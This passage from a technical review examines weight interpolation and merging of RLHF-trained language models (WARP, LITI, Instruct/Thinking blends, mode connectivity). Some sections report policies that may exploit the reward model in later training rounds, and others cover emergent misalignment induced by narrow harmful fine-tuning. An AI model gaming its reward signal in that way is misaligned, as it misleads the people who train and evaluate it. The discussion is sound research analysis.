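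The moving reference also rules out a fixed tie to the starting model as the reason for smooth interpolation. WARP's policies blend smoothly with that model even though the penalty stopped pulling them toward it early in training. The moving penalty and the low learning rate could still help by slowing the policy down. Testing this would require blending the starting model with policies trained with a fixed reference, a moving reference and no penalty, then comparing the three paths. Ramé and colleagues compared these setups only during training.

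### Merging updates that are nearly perpendicular

The policies in a round share a starting model, a reward model and a set of prompts, but their updates point in almost unrelated directions. The angle between two updates was close to 90° in most layers of Gemma 7B, compared with 40° to 80° in earlier work on supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues suspect the difference arises because each reinforcement learning policy trains on its own answers, while supervised models all imitate the same ones. Noise may also contribute, since a single reward per answer gives the optimizer little information about which weights to change.

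The measured angle between the two policies' full weights was about zero, as we would expect if the updates were small. Two perpendicular updates of 0.1% of the weights' size would leave the full weights 0.08° apart, while updates of 15%, the size of Shiromani's SFT stages, would leave them about 12° apart. WARP's updates were therefore much smaller than 15%, but the paper doesn't report their size relative to the weights.

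The angle between updates determines how much an ordinary average shrinks them. If both have length l, averaging them with weight λ on the second gives an update of length

l · √(1 − 2(1 − cos Ω)(λ − λ²))

For an equal mix, this simplifies to l · cos(Ω/2).

| Angle between updates | Length after ordinary averaging | Length after spherical merging |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 94% | 100% |
| 60° | 87% | 100% |
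| 80° | 77% | 100% |
| 90° | 71% | 100% |

Ordinary averaging of two perpendicular updates therefore already includes a step back toward the starting model. Spherical merging avoids this by keeping the full length. For two updates of equal length at exactly 90°, it gives the ordinary average multiplied by 1.41, so the two merged models lie on the same line from the starting model and differ only in their distance from it. The only advantage of spherical merging would then be convenience, because η = 1 always gives a full-length update.

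With more than two policies, the methods also produce merged updates that point in different directions. WARP merges the policies one at a time. For five perpendicular updates of equal length, this multiplies the first two by 0.54 and the last by 0.31. Ramé and colleagues call this way of merging more than two policies "certainly suboptimal", though the results varied little between repeated experiments.

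Spherical merging raised the reward above that of either policy and slightly increased KL, while ordinary averaging lowered KL and changed the reward less. A simple calculation gives the same pattern if we assume that each update alone would raise the reward by g and KL by k, that the reward gain grows with the update's length and the KL increase with the square of its length, and that the two updates affect the outputs in unrelated ways.

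| Merged update | Reward gain | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Either policy alone | g | k |
| Ordinary average of two | g | 0.5k |
| Spherical merge of two | 1.41g | k |

The calculation predicts that as the number of policies M increases, ordinary averaging will keep reducing KL and spherical merging will keep raising the reward. Ramé and colleagues found both trends. The small rise in KL after spherical merging suggests that the updates' effects on the outputs overlap slightly.

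Two nearly perpendicular updates can both raise the same reward, possibly because each combines a useful part, common to both runs, with a larger part specific to its run. At an angle of 87°, the common part could still be 23% of each update's length. Averaging keeps the common part at full strength but shrinks the rest, so the merged policy would get more reward at a given KL. Another possibility is that the two updates raise the reward model's score in different ways, and the merged policy combines both.

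Either way, the angle between the updates makes it hard to apply methods from supervised fine-tuning. An earlier formula for the weight given to the tuned models, η = 2cos Ω / (1 + cos Ω), gives 0.67 for updates 60° apart but zero for perpendicular ones. WARP's updates are nearly perpendicular, so the formula would discard nearly everything the policies had learned.

### Blending one policy and blending several

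Ramé and colleagues applied LITI to the merged policies at six values of η between 0 and 1. The interpolated models consistently had higher reward than checkpoints from the individual training runs at the same KL.

Even when the goal was a model with low KL, training for longer and then choosing a smaller η gave a better result than blending a policy from a shorter run. Merging up to five policies improved the trade-off further.

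Most of the improvement came from merging the policies, not from LITI. When Ramé and colleagues applied LITI to a single policy, the gain in reward was "significantly reduced". They also tried averaging four checkpoints from late in one run, at steps 6,000 to 9,000, before applying LITI. This didn't help, so the extra benefit seems to require separate runs.

We would expect the weak result for a single policy if training had moved the weights along a fairly straight path, because a blended model would then resemble an earlier checkpoint. LITI is still useful in practice because it gives a range of models after training without saving checkpoints or guessing the right stopping point.

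Merging two policies also takes twice as much training as producing one, so comparing the merged policy with each separate run at equal KL does not control for computation. A single run with twice as many answers per step would have less noise in its gradients and might recover some of the benefit. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the extra training but present it as an advantage, because it lets developers use more computation to get a better model.

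### Why the reward curve bends

Plotted against KL, the reward of WARP's blended models rises quickly at first and then flattens. Ramé and colleagues explain the shape by assuming that the network's outputs change linearly along the path. In their proof, the blended model then gives each answer the probability

(1 − η) · π_0(y|x) + η · π_1(y|x)

where π_0 is the starting model and π_1 the tuned one. KL is a convex function, so the mixture's KL from the starting model can't exceed η times that of the tuned model. They add an assumption based on their measurements, that the blended model's reward is at least as high as a straight line between the two models' rewards would predict. Together, these put every blended model on or above the straight line between the two endpoints in a plot of reward against KL.

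The proof of the bound on KL assumes that the network's probabilities are linear in its weights. This is a less natural assumption than linearity of the logits, which the network computes first and then converts into probabilities. A network whose logits are perfectly linear in its weights can still break the bound. In the earlier example with a single changed weight, the logit changed exactly linearly with η, yet 70% of the update kept 97% of the KL. Ramé and colleagues note that other researchers have found limits to the linear approximation.

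Mixing the two models' probabilities would also give a different reward curve from the one measured. If the model behaved like the starting model a fraction 1 − η of the time and like the tuned model otherwise, its average reward would lie on a straight line between the rewards of the two models. The measured reward was above that line, so the blended network does better than choosing randomly between the two models in those proportions.

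The measured KL was convex in η but "almost linear", so applying half the update gives a KL much closer to half the full value than to the quarter that the η² rule predicts. The rule therefore seems to fit these policies poorly over most of the path, though it may still hold close to the starting model.

Under the small-change rules, the reward curve bends because KL grows slowly at first. In WARP, however, KL was nearly proportional to η, and the curve bent mainly because the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. One possible reason is that training continued past the point where more of the same change was useful.

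The curves were smooth in both cases, so smoothness alone isn't evidence that the update is small enough for the expansion to work. Each point on the published curves is an average over many prompts and tokens, which can hide abrupt switches in individual answers. Plotting token probabilities along the path would reveal such switches.

### Repeating the procedure

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds of WARP, with 9,000 steps in the first, 7,000 in each of the next two and 5,000 in each of the last two. The trade-off between reward and KL improved with each round, but by less in later rounds.

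Starting each round from η = 0.3 keeps the policy from moving too quickly. If the merged updates from the first four rounds all had the same length and direction, the fifth round would begin only 1.2 times that length from the SFT model. If they had the same length but were all perpendicular to each other, it would begin 0.6 times that length away, closer than the merged policy at the end of the first round. Ramé and colleagues compare η to a learning rate for the outer loop. In the second round, starting from η = 0.5 gave better results at high KL, while η = 0.3 was better at KL below 65.

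Blending the final policy with the original SFT model, two rounds of training earlier, worked about as well as blending it with the model that began the second round. This is some evidence that the useful region of weights extends beyond one run's update.

A reward model becomes less reliable as a policy moves away from the SFT model, so they also compared the answers directly with those of three open models from Mistral. A slightly better answer scored 0.5, a better one 1 and a much better one 1.5, with negative scores for worse answers.

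| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| REINFORCE with moving reference | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

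The single policy with a moving reference was about as good as the Gemma 1.1 release. The first round of WARP improved preference scores by 0.05 to 0.07, and two more rounds added 0.03 to 0.05. After that, the reward kept improving but the preference scores did not, perhaps because the later policies were exploiting the reward model.

One sign of this is that answers grew longer as KL increased, and the third round's answers were longer than the first round's even at the same KL. Training a separate policy with a length penalty fixed the problem. Merging that policy with one trained without the penalty reduced the length and improved the trade-off between reward and KL, which fits the idea that merging works best when the policies differ.

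The third-round model also scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1 on six standard tests.

| Test | Subject | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP | Programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |

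These scores show that the final model is good, but not how much interpolation contributed. Gemma 7B 1.1 is a separate release with its own training recipe. Measuring forgetting would require scores for the SFT model that WARP started from, and isolating the effect of LITI would require scores for the same policy at several values of η.

### Later use and independent tests

Google later used improved versions of WARP and two related methods in the reinforcement learning phase for Gemma 3, a released family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The report doesn't specify which of WARP's stages the developers kept. They also trained the models to imitate a larger one and added rewards for correct code and mathematics, so we can't judge from Gemma 3's scores how well interpolation works.

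Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a more informative test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeated RLHF four times, training a new reward model on fresh preferences each time, and compared three starting points for the next policy: the original SFT model, the latest policy, and a LITI blend of the latest policy with the model it had started from. The policy had 410 million parameters. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger reward model replaced human raters.

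Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. After the latter policy exploited the reward model in the second round, its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. LITI fell between the two and improved steadily on average. It did better with a larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might match restarting from the SFT model with more rounds.

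LITI did not fix the runs that had exploited the reward model most heavily. This makes sense because interpolation shortens an update without changing its direction. If an update mainly makes the model better at exploiting the reward model, keeping 30% of it leaves a milder version of the same fault. The next round then has to correct that fault, starting from a policy that may no longer produce varied enough answers to do so.

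The experiment doesn't test WARP as a whole, because Wolf and colleagues didn't merge separate policies or use a moving reference, and their model was much smaller than WARP's. Its result does agree with WARP's weak result for a single policy.

*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) applies interpolation within each step of reinforcement learning. The method makes several quick updates and then interpolates before continuing. An experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base replaced the interpolation with a KL penalty and compared average mathematics scores after 200 steps.

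| Quick updates per step | Interpolation coefficient | Score with interpolation | Score with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 45.44 | 40.64 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 46.14 | 0 (collapsed after step 80) |

The difference may arise partly because interpolation acts on the weights directly. Keeping a fifth of a weight change always makes it five times smaller. A KL penalty only changes the gradient, so a large enough step can still harm the policy. But this evidence comes from a single model, and a different penalty strength might have prevented the collapse.

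### Interpolating the reference instead of the weights

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, interpolate between the reference policies used in the penalty rather than between trained weights. They begin with a problem in PPO, where the KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model and clipping keeps it near the current policy. As training moves these two models apart, fewer policies are close to both.

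Their solution replaces this with two KL penalties, one for each model:

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)]

Here π_0 is the starting model, π_t is the current policy, and α sets the balance between them. Adding the logarithms shows that this has the same effect as a single penalty toward the reference

π_ref(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1−α)

Suppose the starting model gives the better of two answers a probability of 10% and the current policy gives it 45%. With α = 0.5, the combined reference gives it 23%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities would be 27.5%.

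He and colleagues first added the two penalties to PPO and trained models to be helpful. They used another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to judge the answers to 1,000 test prompts.

| Method | Average reward | Wins against starting model | Wins against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.070 | 80.87% | – |
| Two penalties, no clipping | 9.522 | 88.40% | 58.52% |
| Two penalties and clipping | 9.581 | 90.37% | 60.39% |

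Both versions also reached higher reward at a given KL. The full method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), uses the same objective without PPO. It applies weighted SFT to the policy's own answers, giving more weight to those with high reward and those that are also likely under the starting model. The paper reports that DAR outperforms standard RLHF and online preference methods.

Part of the benefit may come from a weaker tie to the starting model. Suppose training found the exact optimum for each reference and then updated π_t. The policy would converge on

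π(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / (αβ))

which is the ideal policy for an ordinary KL penalty of strength αβ. In this idealized case, the penalty toward the current policy affects the route and the speed but not the destination. With α = 0.1, the destination is the same as with a fixed penalty one tenth as strong.

WARP's moving reference has no such endpoint. If α is zero, each reference update adds r/β to the logarithm of an answer's relative probability, and the policy keeps moving toward the answers with the highest reward. The limited number of steps and the later interpolation keep WARP's final model near its start, while DAR retains a permanent but weaker pull toward the starting model.

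DAR's reference also suggests a way to test whether a network behaves linearly between two sets of weights. If its logits changed linearly, LITI would produce next-token probabilities proportional to π_0^(1−η) · π_1^η, the same kind of mixture applied one token at a time. Researchers could compare this prediction with a blended model's actual probabilities, since both endpoint models' token probabilities are easy to compute. When the tuned model is the ideal policy for a penalty of strength β, mixing the probabilities of whole answers in this way gives the ideal policy for a penalty of β/η, so keeping half of the update would be like doubling the penalty.

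## How far the straight path stays smooth

WARP's curves were smooth, but its updates were fairly small and its policies shared a starting model, so we can't tell from the curves which of these mattered. To separate the two, we need cases such as large updates that still interpolate well or small ones that change behaviour abruptly.

### What counts as smooth

"Smooth" can mean several things. The weakest requirement is that no blended model does worse than both of the models it came from. A stricter one is that every blend scores at least as well as the corresponding point on the chord, the straight line between the two models' scores. "Smooth" can also mean that the score moves in only one direction, or that it changes gradually, with equal steps in η producing roughly equal changes.

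Suppose the starting model scores 40 and the tuned model scores 80. A halfway model that scores 30 is below both. A halfway model that scores 50 is between them but below the chord, the straight line joining the two scores, which is at 60 there. If every model up to η = 0.5 scores 40 and every model beyond it scores 80, the score never falls, but the whole change happens in a single jump just past η = 0.5.

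Work on linear mode connectivity mostly tests for a dip. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses the loss barrier,

max L(θ_η) − ½ · (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where L is the loss (lower is better), θ_A and θ_B are the two models, and the maximum covers sampled points on the line between them. This works well when the models are about equally good. With losses of 2 and 4, however, the barrier is at least 1 even if the loss follows the chord exactly, because the worse model alone is 1 above the average.

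*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* reports a sharp loss barrier between a DPO model and one trained with RIFT, a variant of SFT that weights answers by reward, even though the DPO update's norm was about a thirteenth of the SFT update's. The barrier may reflect how the paper measured loss. The quoted losses rise from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64, and the highest is the DPO model's own loss rather than a peak between the two models. The test measured how well each model predicted the bare final answer straight after the question, which penalizes a model that reasons at length first. By accuracy, the DPO model was the best of the six in the main comparison, with 93.5% on school mathematics against 87–88% for the others. Measuring accuracy along the path would be a better test.

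### A shared start

The usual explanation for smooth interpolation is that the two models share part of their training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between independently trained networks often has a very high loss. Straight low-loss paths typically exist only if the networks shared early training or one network's weights are rearranged to match the other's.

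In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network identically up to some point, then continued training them with different data orders. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with image classifiers and found that the later the copies separated, the lower the loss along the straight path between them. The shared period could be short compared with the whole of training.

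Rearrangement works because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In the two-weight example, flipping both signs turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), and the bad midpoint disappears. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* applies this idea to independently trained language models, using rotations and other changes that don't alter the outputs. Such matching can also bring the models closer together, so it doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of a shared arrangement.

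In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. They started with a LLaMA-7B model already tuned to follow instructions and trained separate copies with PPO on different reward models. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. They then tested whether each reward of a blended model was on or above the straight line between the original models' rewards. The blends passed this test for summaries, answers to technical questions, film reviews and a conversational assistant.

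Blending two policies worked about as well as training a new policy for each balance of the two rewards. On a measure of the overall trade-off, where lower is better, the blends scored 0.367 on news summaries and the separately trained policies scored 0.340. On Reddit post summaries, the blends scored 1.176 and the separately trained policies scored 1.186.

We can't tell from these experiments whether the shared start or the low-rank updates were responsible, because all the policies were trained with LoRA. The paper's theoretical argument also assumes that the weights stay close together and that each reward is roughly quadratic around its optimum. In this account, pretraining helps partly because it keeps the weights from diverging, so the two explanations overlap.

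*Diffract* (2026) varied how much training the models had shared. It took checkpoints from several points in pretraining, trained copies further on different material, such as mathematics, ordinary text or instructions, and then interpolated between the copies. The further training usually lasted 20 billion tokens.

| Tokens of shared pretraining | Share of total training in common | Quality of the blends |
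|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 50% | Below the chord |
| 400 billion | 95% | About on the chord |
| 4 trillion, 1B model | 99.5% | Slightly above the chord |
| 4 trillion, 7B model | 99.5% | Clearly above the chord |

A 13-billion-parameter model with 5 trillion tokens of shared pretraining also produced blends clearly above the chord. All the pairs had a common starting point, so that alone wasn't enough for good blends. The starting model also had to be well trained, and larger models did better. More pretraining might also reduce how far training on the same 20 billion tokens moves the weights, so distance could still be part of the explanation.

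*Task Vector Descent* (2026) says that shared history and a large number of parameters are reasons to expect fine-tuned language models to interpolate well, but that neither guarantees it. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that straight paths sometimes fail outside computer vision, and cites evidence that disconnected models rely on different attributes of their inputs.

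### Large and dense updates

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, provide one of the best tests of whether updates need to be small for interpolation to be smooth. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO (without a KL penalty) and with evolution strategies, which don't use gradients. At each step, evolution strategies test 30 versions of the model, each with different random noise added to all its weights, and then move the weights toward the noise that produced higher rewards. They used each method to train the model on the same four tasks in sequence, starting with an arithmetic game called Countdown.

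| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| KL from the starting model on Countdown | 0.21 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Norm of the update, over the four tasks | 87–173 | 1.0–1.8 |
| Weights changed by 0.00001 or less | 2–4% | 88% |
| Stable rank | 1,078–1,100 | 60–103 |

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 4 for the diagonal update in the earlier 4×4 example and 1 for the uniform one. Unlike exact rank, it hardly changes when rounding adds many tiny singular values.

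Hoy and colleagues then tested five points along the line between the two trained models, including the endpoints, and found no significant drop in accuracy. The models in between often matched or beat both endpoints. GRPO had moved the weights far less than the other training method, so this line is almost the same as the line from the other trained model back to the starting model. The result is strong evidence that an update doesn't have to be short, sparse or low-rank to avoid a drop in accuracy along its path.

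The test says less about gradual change, since both endpoints had similar accuracy and five points could miss a narrow drop. The update from evolution strategies was also large mainly because it contained a great deal of noise. If each step adds independent noise, the norm should be about

α · √(dT/N)

for learning rate α, d weights, T steps and N noise samples per step. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 samples, this gives 86.6, and the measured norm was 87.3. After 400 steps the formula gives 173.2, and the measured norm was 173.0. Random movement therefore explains nearly all of the distance. Since the outputs on Countdown moved by only 0.21 nats, a small change in outputs could still help explain the smooth path.

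Models can also interpolate well when they behave very differently. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blended the Instruct version of Qwen3, which answers directly, with the Thinking version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first. The distance between their weights was 7.9% of the weights' size for the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% for the 30-billion-parameter pair. Two pairs from earlier successful merges differed by only 0.55% and 0.64%, and the reinforcement learning updates that Shiromani measured in Olmo-3 were 0.15% or less. The differences between the Qwen3 models were also dense, but none of the blended models broke down.

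The direction of the line matters, because other changes of the same size ruined the models. Lan and colleagues discarded half of the weight differences at random and doubled the rest, and the models lost almost all ability to use language. Each weight had either none of its intended change or twice as much, so the damaged model was exactly as far from the complete one as the Instruct and Thinking models are from each other.

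Random movement is sometimes less harmful. If a typical weight is about 0.02, evolution strategies moved the weights by about 7% of their size by the end of the first task, and that model worked well. Discarding the differences may have done more damage because it caused the largest errors in the weights that post-training had changed most.

The two Qwen models may also share some training after pretraining, since they are more similar to each other than either is to the pretrained model. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Instruct and Thinking models differ by 0.027 from each other, but by 0.056 and 0.064 from the pretrained model.

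### From direct answers to reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested the same pair in more detail. In the table, η is the Thinking model's share of the blend. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests whether answers follow exact instructions. The last column gives the share of AIME answers that contain the marker the Thinking model uses to end its reasoning.

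| η | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | AIME answers with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 83.5 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 48.9 | 79.7 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 70.2 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 85.9 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 66.2 | 86.9 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 86.6 | 99.9% |

Whether this path is smooth depends on the test. AIME accuracy rises fairly steadily and stays within 7 points of the straight line between the endpoint scores. GPQA accuracy makes about four fifths of its gain by η = 0.4 and then levels off. The IFEval score falls to almost 15 points below the Instruct model's, then jumps 17 points between η = 0.5 and η = 0.6.

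The IFEval scores make it hard to rely on a general guarantee about blended models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that blends of Instruct and Thinking models can't have a much higher loss than the worse of the two, because both come from the same pretrained model. The scores don't strictly disprove this, since the proposition concerns loss and allows some increase. But at η = 0.5, the blend is still much worse at following instructions than either original model.

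Much of the dip probably comes from formatting. At η = 0.4, the blend answered one multiple-choice question with long reasoning, then wrote a tool-call tag instead of the marker that closes the reasoning. A program that checks an answer's format or length would count all of that reasoning as part of the answer. The average IFEval response grew from 1,174 tokens for the Instruct model to 6,492 at η = 0.4. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to questions that limit answer length. Lan and colleagues likewise found that lower creative writing scores came mainly from mixed formats, not worse writing.

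The marker also makes the change look more sudden than it is. On GPQA, the average response grew from 570 tokens to 5,634 by η = 0.4, although only 4% of responses contained the marker. The model was already reasoning at length but rarely closed the reasoning. *MI-Distillation* (2026) compared the reasoning texts using numerical representations of their meaning and found that they shifted gradually with η. Texts from neighbouring values of η were much more similar than texts from opposite ends of the range.

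Wu and colleagues also blended only some of the layers at η = 0.8 and kept the rest from the Instruct model. Blending the first, middle or last third alone produced the marker in 0%, 11% and 31% of AIME answers, respectively. Blending the last two thirds together produced it in every answer, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. We would expect this if the marker appears only once enough of the update is present.

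Behaviour changes at different points in different models. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, Wu and colleagues put the main transition between η = 0.5 and η = 0.8. In a blend of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it fell between 0.4 and 0.8. The larger Qwen pair had a milder dip on IFEval, 4.6 points below the Instruct model's score, and the two models' weights were also closer together. We would expect this if distance matters, but two pairs of different sizes are weak evidence.

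Lan and colleagues suggest that a blend resembles an intermediate checkpoint from a training run that turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model. This could explain why some blends were more accurate and more concise than the Thinking model, if later training had mainly lengthened its answers. They acknowledge that Qwen's developers didn't train the models that way, so no real checkpoints exist to compare with the blends.

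### What an average can hide

Even if every prompt switches abruptly at its own value of η, the average score can rise gradually, as in the earlier example with evenly spread thresholds. More generally, if the average score is A before tuning and B afterwards, and the thresholds are unrelated to how much each prompt gains, the average along the path is

A + (B − A) · F(η)

where F(η) is the share of prompts with thresholds below η. Thresholds packed into a narrow range therefore make the average jump too.

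Wu and colleagues' results for the 30-billion-parameter pair are good evidence that thresholds vary by prompt type. The table shows the share of responses with the closing marker.

| η | AIME 2025 | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.55 | 1.5% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.6 | 48.1% | 74.3% | 90.1% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

At η = 0.6, the same model closed its reasoning properly in nine out of ten science answers but only about half of its mathematics answers. The GPQA figures closely match a normal distribution of thresholds with mean η = 0.56 and standard deviation 0.03, which would give 2%, 37% and 91% at the first three values of η.

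Accuracy also improves at different values of η for different tests. Lan and colleagues repeated their measurements 20 times at intervals of 0.01 between η = 0.6 and 0.7. With the 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, and on the harder AIME 2025 between 0.61 and 0.65. On the still harder HMMT 2025, scores didn't start to improve much until about 0.69. An average of the three would rise more gradually than any one of them.

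None of this shows that single prompts switch abruptly. When 48% of AIME answers contain the marker, the model might always use it on about half of the problems and never on the others, which would support the averaging explanation. Or it might use the marker about half the time on every problem, which would mean that each prompt's probabilities are changing gradually.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by plotting a separate curve for each prompt. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to every AIME problem at each setting, enough to estimate each problem's rate to within about 6 percentage points (one standard error). But they and the other interpolation studies here report only averages. The same uncertainty applies to WARP's curves.

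### Abrupt changes from small updates

In emergent misalignment, a low-rank update seems to cause an abrupt change. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a rank-one adapter and reported a sharp transition during training, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

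Rao and colleagues trained a similar adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To look for sharp turns, they compared the direction the adapter moved in the five steps before each checkpoint with its direction in the five steps after. They saw a turn around step 200 of the first phase of harmful training, but not in later phases. Across their experiments, such turns had no consistent link with how often the model gave misaligned answers.

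A sharp change during training also isn't evidence of a sharp change along the straight line. If training changed direction partway, the line from the starting model to the finished one would bypass the turn. The adapter's effect may not have been small, because it multiplied its rank-one update by a large scaling factor, α = 256. The way of counting misaligned answers could also make the change look more sudden. Rao and colleagues had a language model rate alignment from 0 to 100 and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, so many answers drifting from 35 to 25 would look like a jump.

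The direction of a change can matter much more than its size. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), adding a vector to an unmodified model's activations raised the rate of misalignment to 45.4% as the vector's strength increased, while a random vector of the same norm had no effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, a rank-one adapter that caused misalignment had learned a direction almost unrelated to the main misalignment direction (cosine 0.04). So different low-rank changes can produce similar behaviour, and we can't infer from low rank or a small norm how quickly behaviour will change along the path.

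The best test for safety would measure refusals at many values of η, but the available evidence is indirect. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the outputs of a safer model into those of Llama-3.1-8B. The model refused 38% of harmful requests at a mixing strength of 0.1, 91% at 0.5 and 90.4% at 0.75. Refusals can therefore level off halfway even when no weights are blended, so a similar curve for blended weights wouldn't by itself show that the network behaves nonlinearly between the two models.

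*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests a LoRA safety update at strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, using jailbreak attempts and harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse. It tests no strengths between 0 and 0.5, so it can't show how refusals first emerge.

A broader test suggests that low-rank updates can usually be scaled safely. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) describes a rule for choosing how much of a finished LoRA update to keep. Of the strengths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the rule selects the largest for which the estimated upper limit on regression is within 10% at that strength and every smaller one. Of 24 trained models, 17 kept the full update, six kept 75% and one kept 50%. For the 17 models, the estimated limit was therefore within 10% at all four strengths. This doesn't rule out sudden improvements or a narrow dip in performance between the tested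 strengths.

### Past the tuned model

Extrapolating beyond η = 1 is a harder test, because nothing guarantees that the model at the far end works. Hoy and colleagues extrapolated past this point along both of their trained updates. In the GRPO direction, task accuracy rose quickly up to the trained model and then fell quickly. General abilities also declined faster than in the other trained direction or in random ones.

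The comparison measured movement along the GRPO and evolution strategies directions by distance in the weights. Because the evolution strategies update was about 90 times longer, moving an equal distance takes the GRPO model much further in terms of η, which measures distance as a multiple of the update's length. For example, a distance of 10 is about ten times the length of the GRPO update after the first task, but only about a ninth of the length of the evolution strategies update. GRPO's direction may therefore be more sensitive per unit of distance without being less smooth per unit of η.

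Extrapolation keeps repeating the same update, whereas further training can change direction as the reward changes. *On Predictability* forecasts later weights by following the strongest direction of the update over time, so its forecasts don't show that one fixed update will keep working beyond η = 1.

### The missing comparison

Testing whether sparsity or low rank makes interpolation smoother would require updates that share a starting model, norm and output KL but differ in sparsity and rank. Hoy and colleagues come closest, but their two updates also differed in norm. An experiment could separate sparsity from rank by restricting which weights can change during training.

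| Weights free to move in each matrix | Entries changed | Rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| One row | Few | One |
| Scattered entries | Few | High |
| All, through a rank-one LoRA | Nearly all | One |
| All, without restriction | Nearly all | High |

All four runs would need the same reward and prompts. Training would also have to aim for a chosen norm and KL from the start, because the two change at different rates, and rescaling the updates afterwards to match one would usually leave the other unequal. Some of the restricted runs might never reach both targets.

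A second set of runs could then vary the norm while keeping the KL and the type of update fixed, for example by adding changes that barely affect the outputs. Evolution strategies produced something like this by accident. Researchers would need to plot a separate curve for each prompt and keep the blended weights in 32-bit precision, since rounding could create false switches.

Researchers could test how much rank matters without any new training by interpolating existing full updates and their rank-one versions, after checking that the two have similar KL at η = 1. *On Predictability* describes rank-one versions of finished reinforcement learning updates that had the original norm and nearly the same accuracy. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports keeping over 99% of performance with about 0.58% of the parameters.
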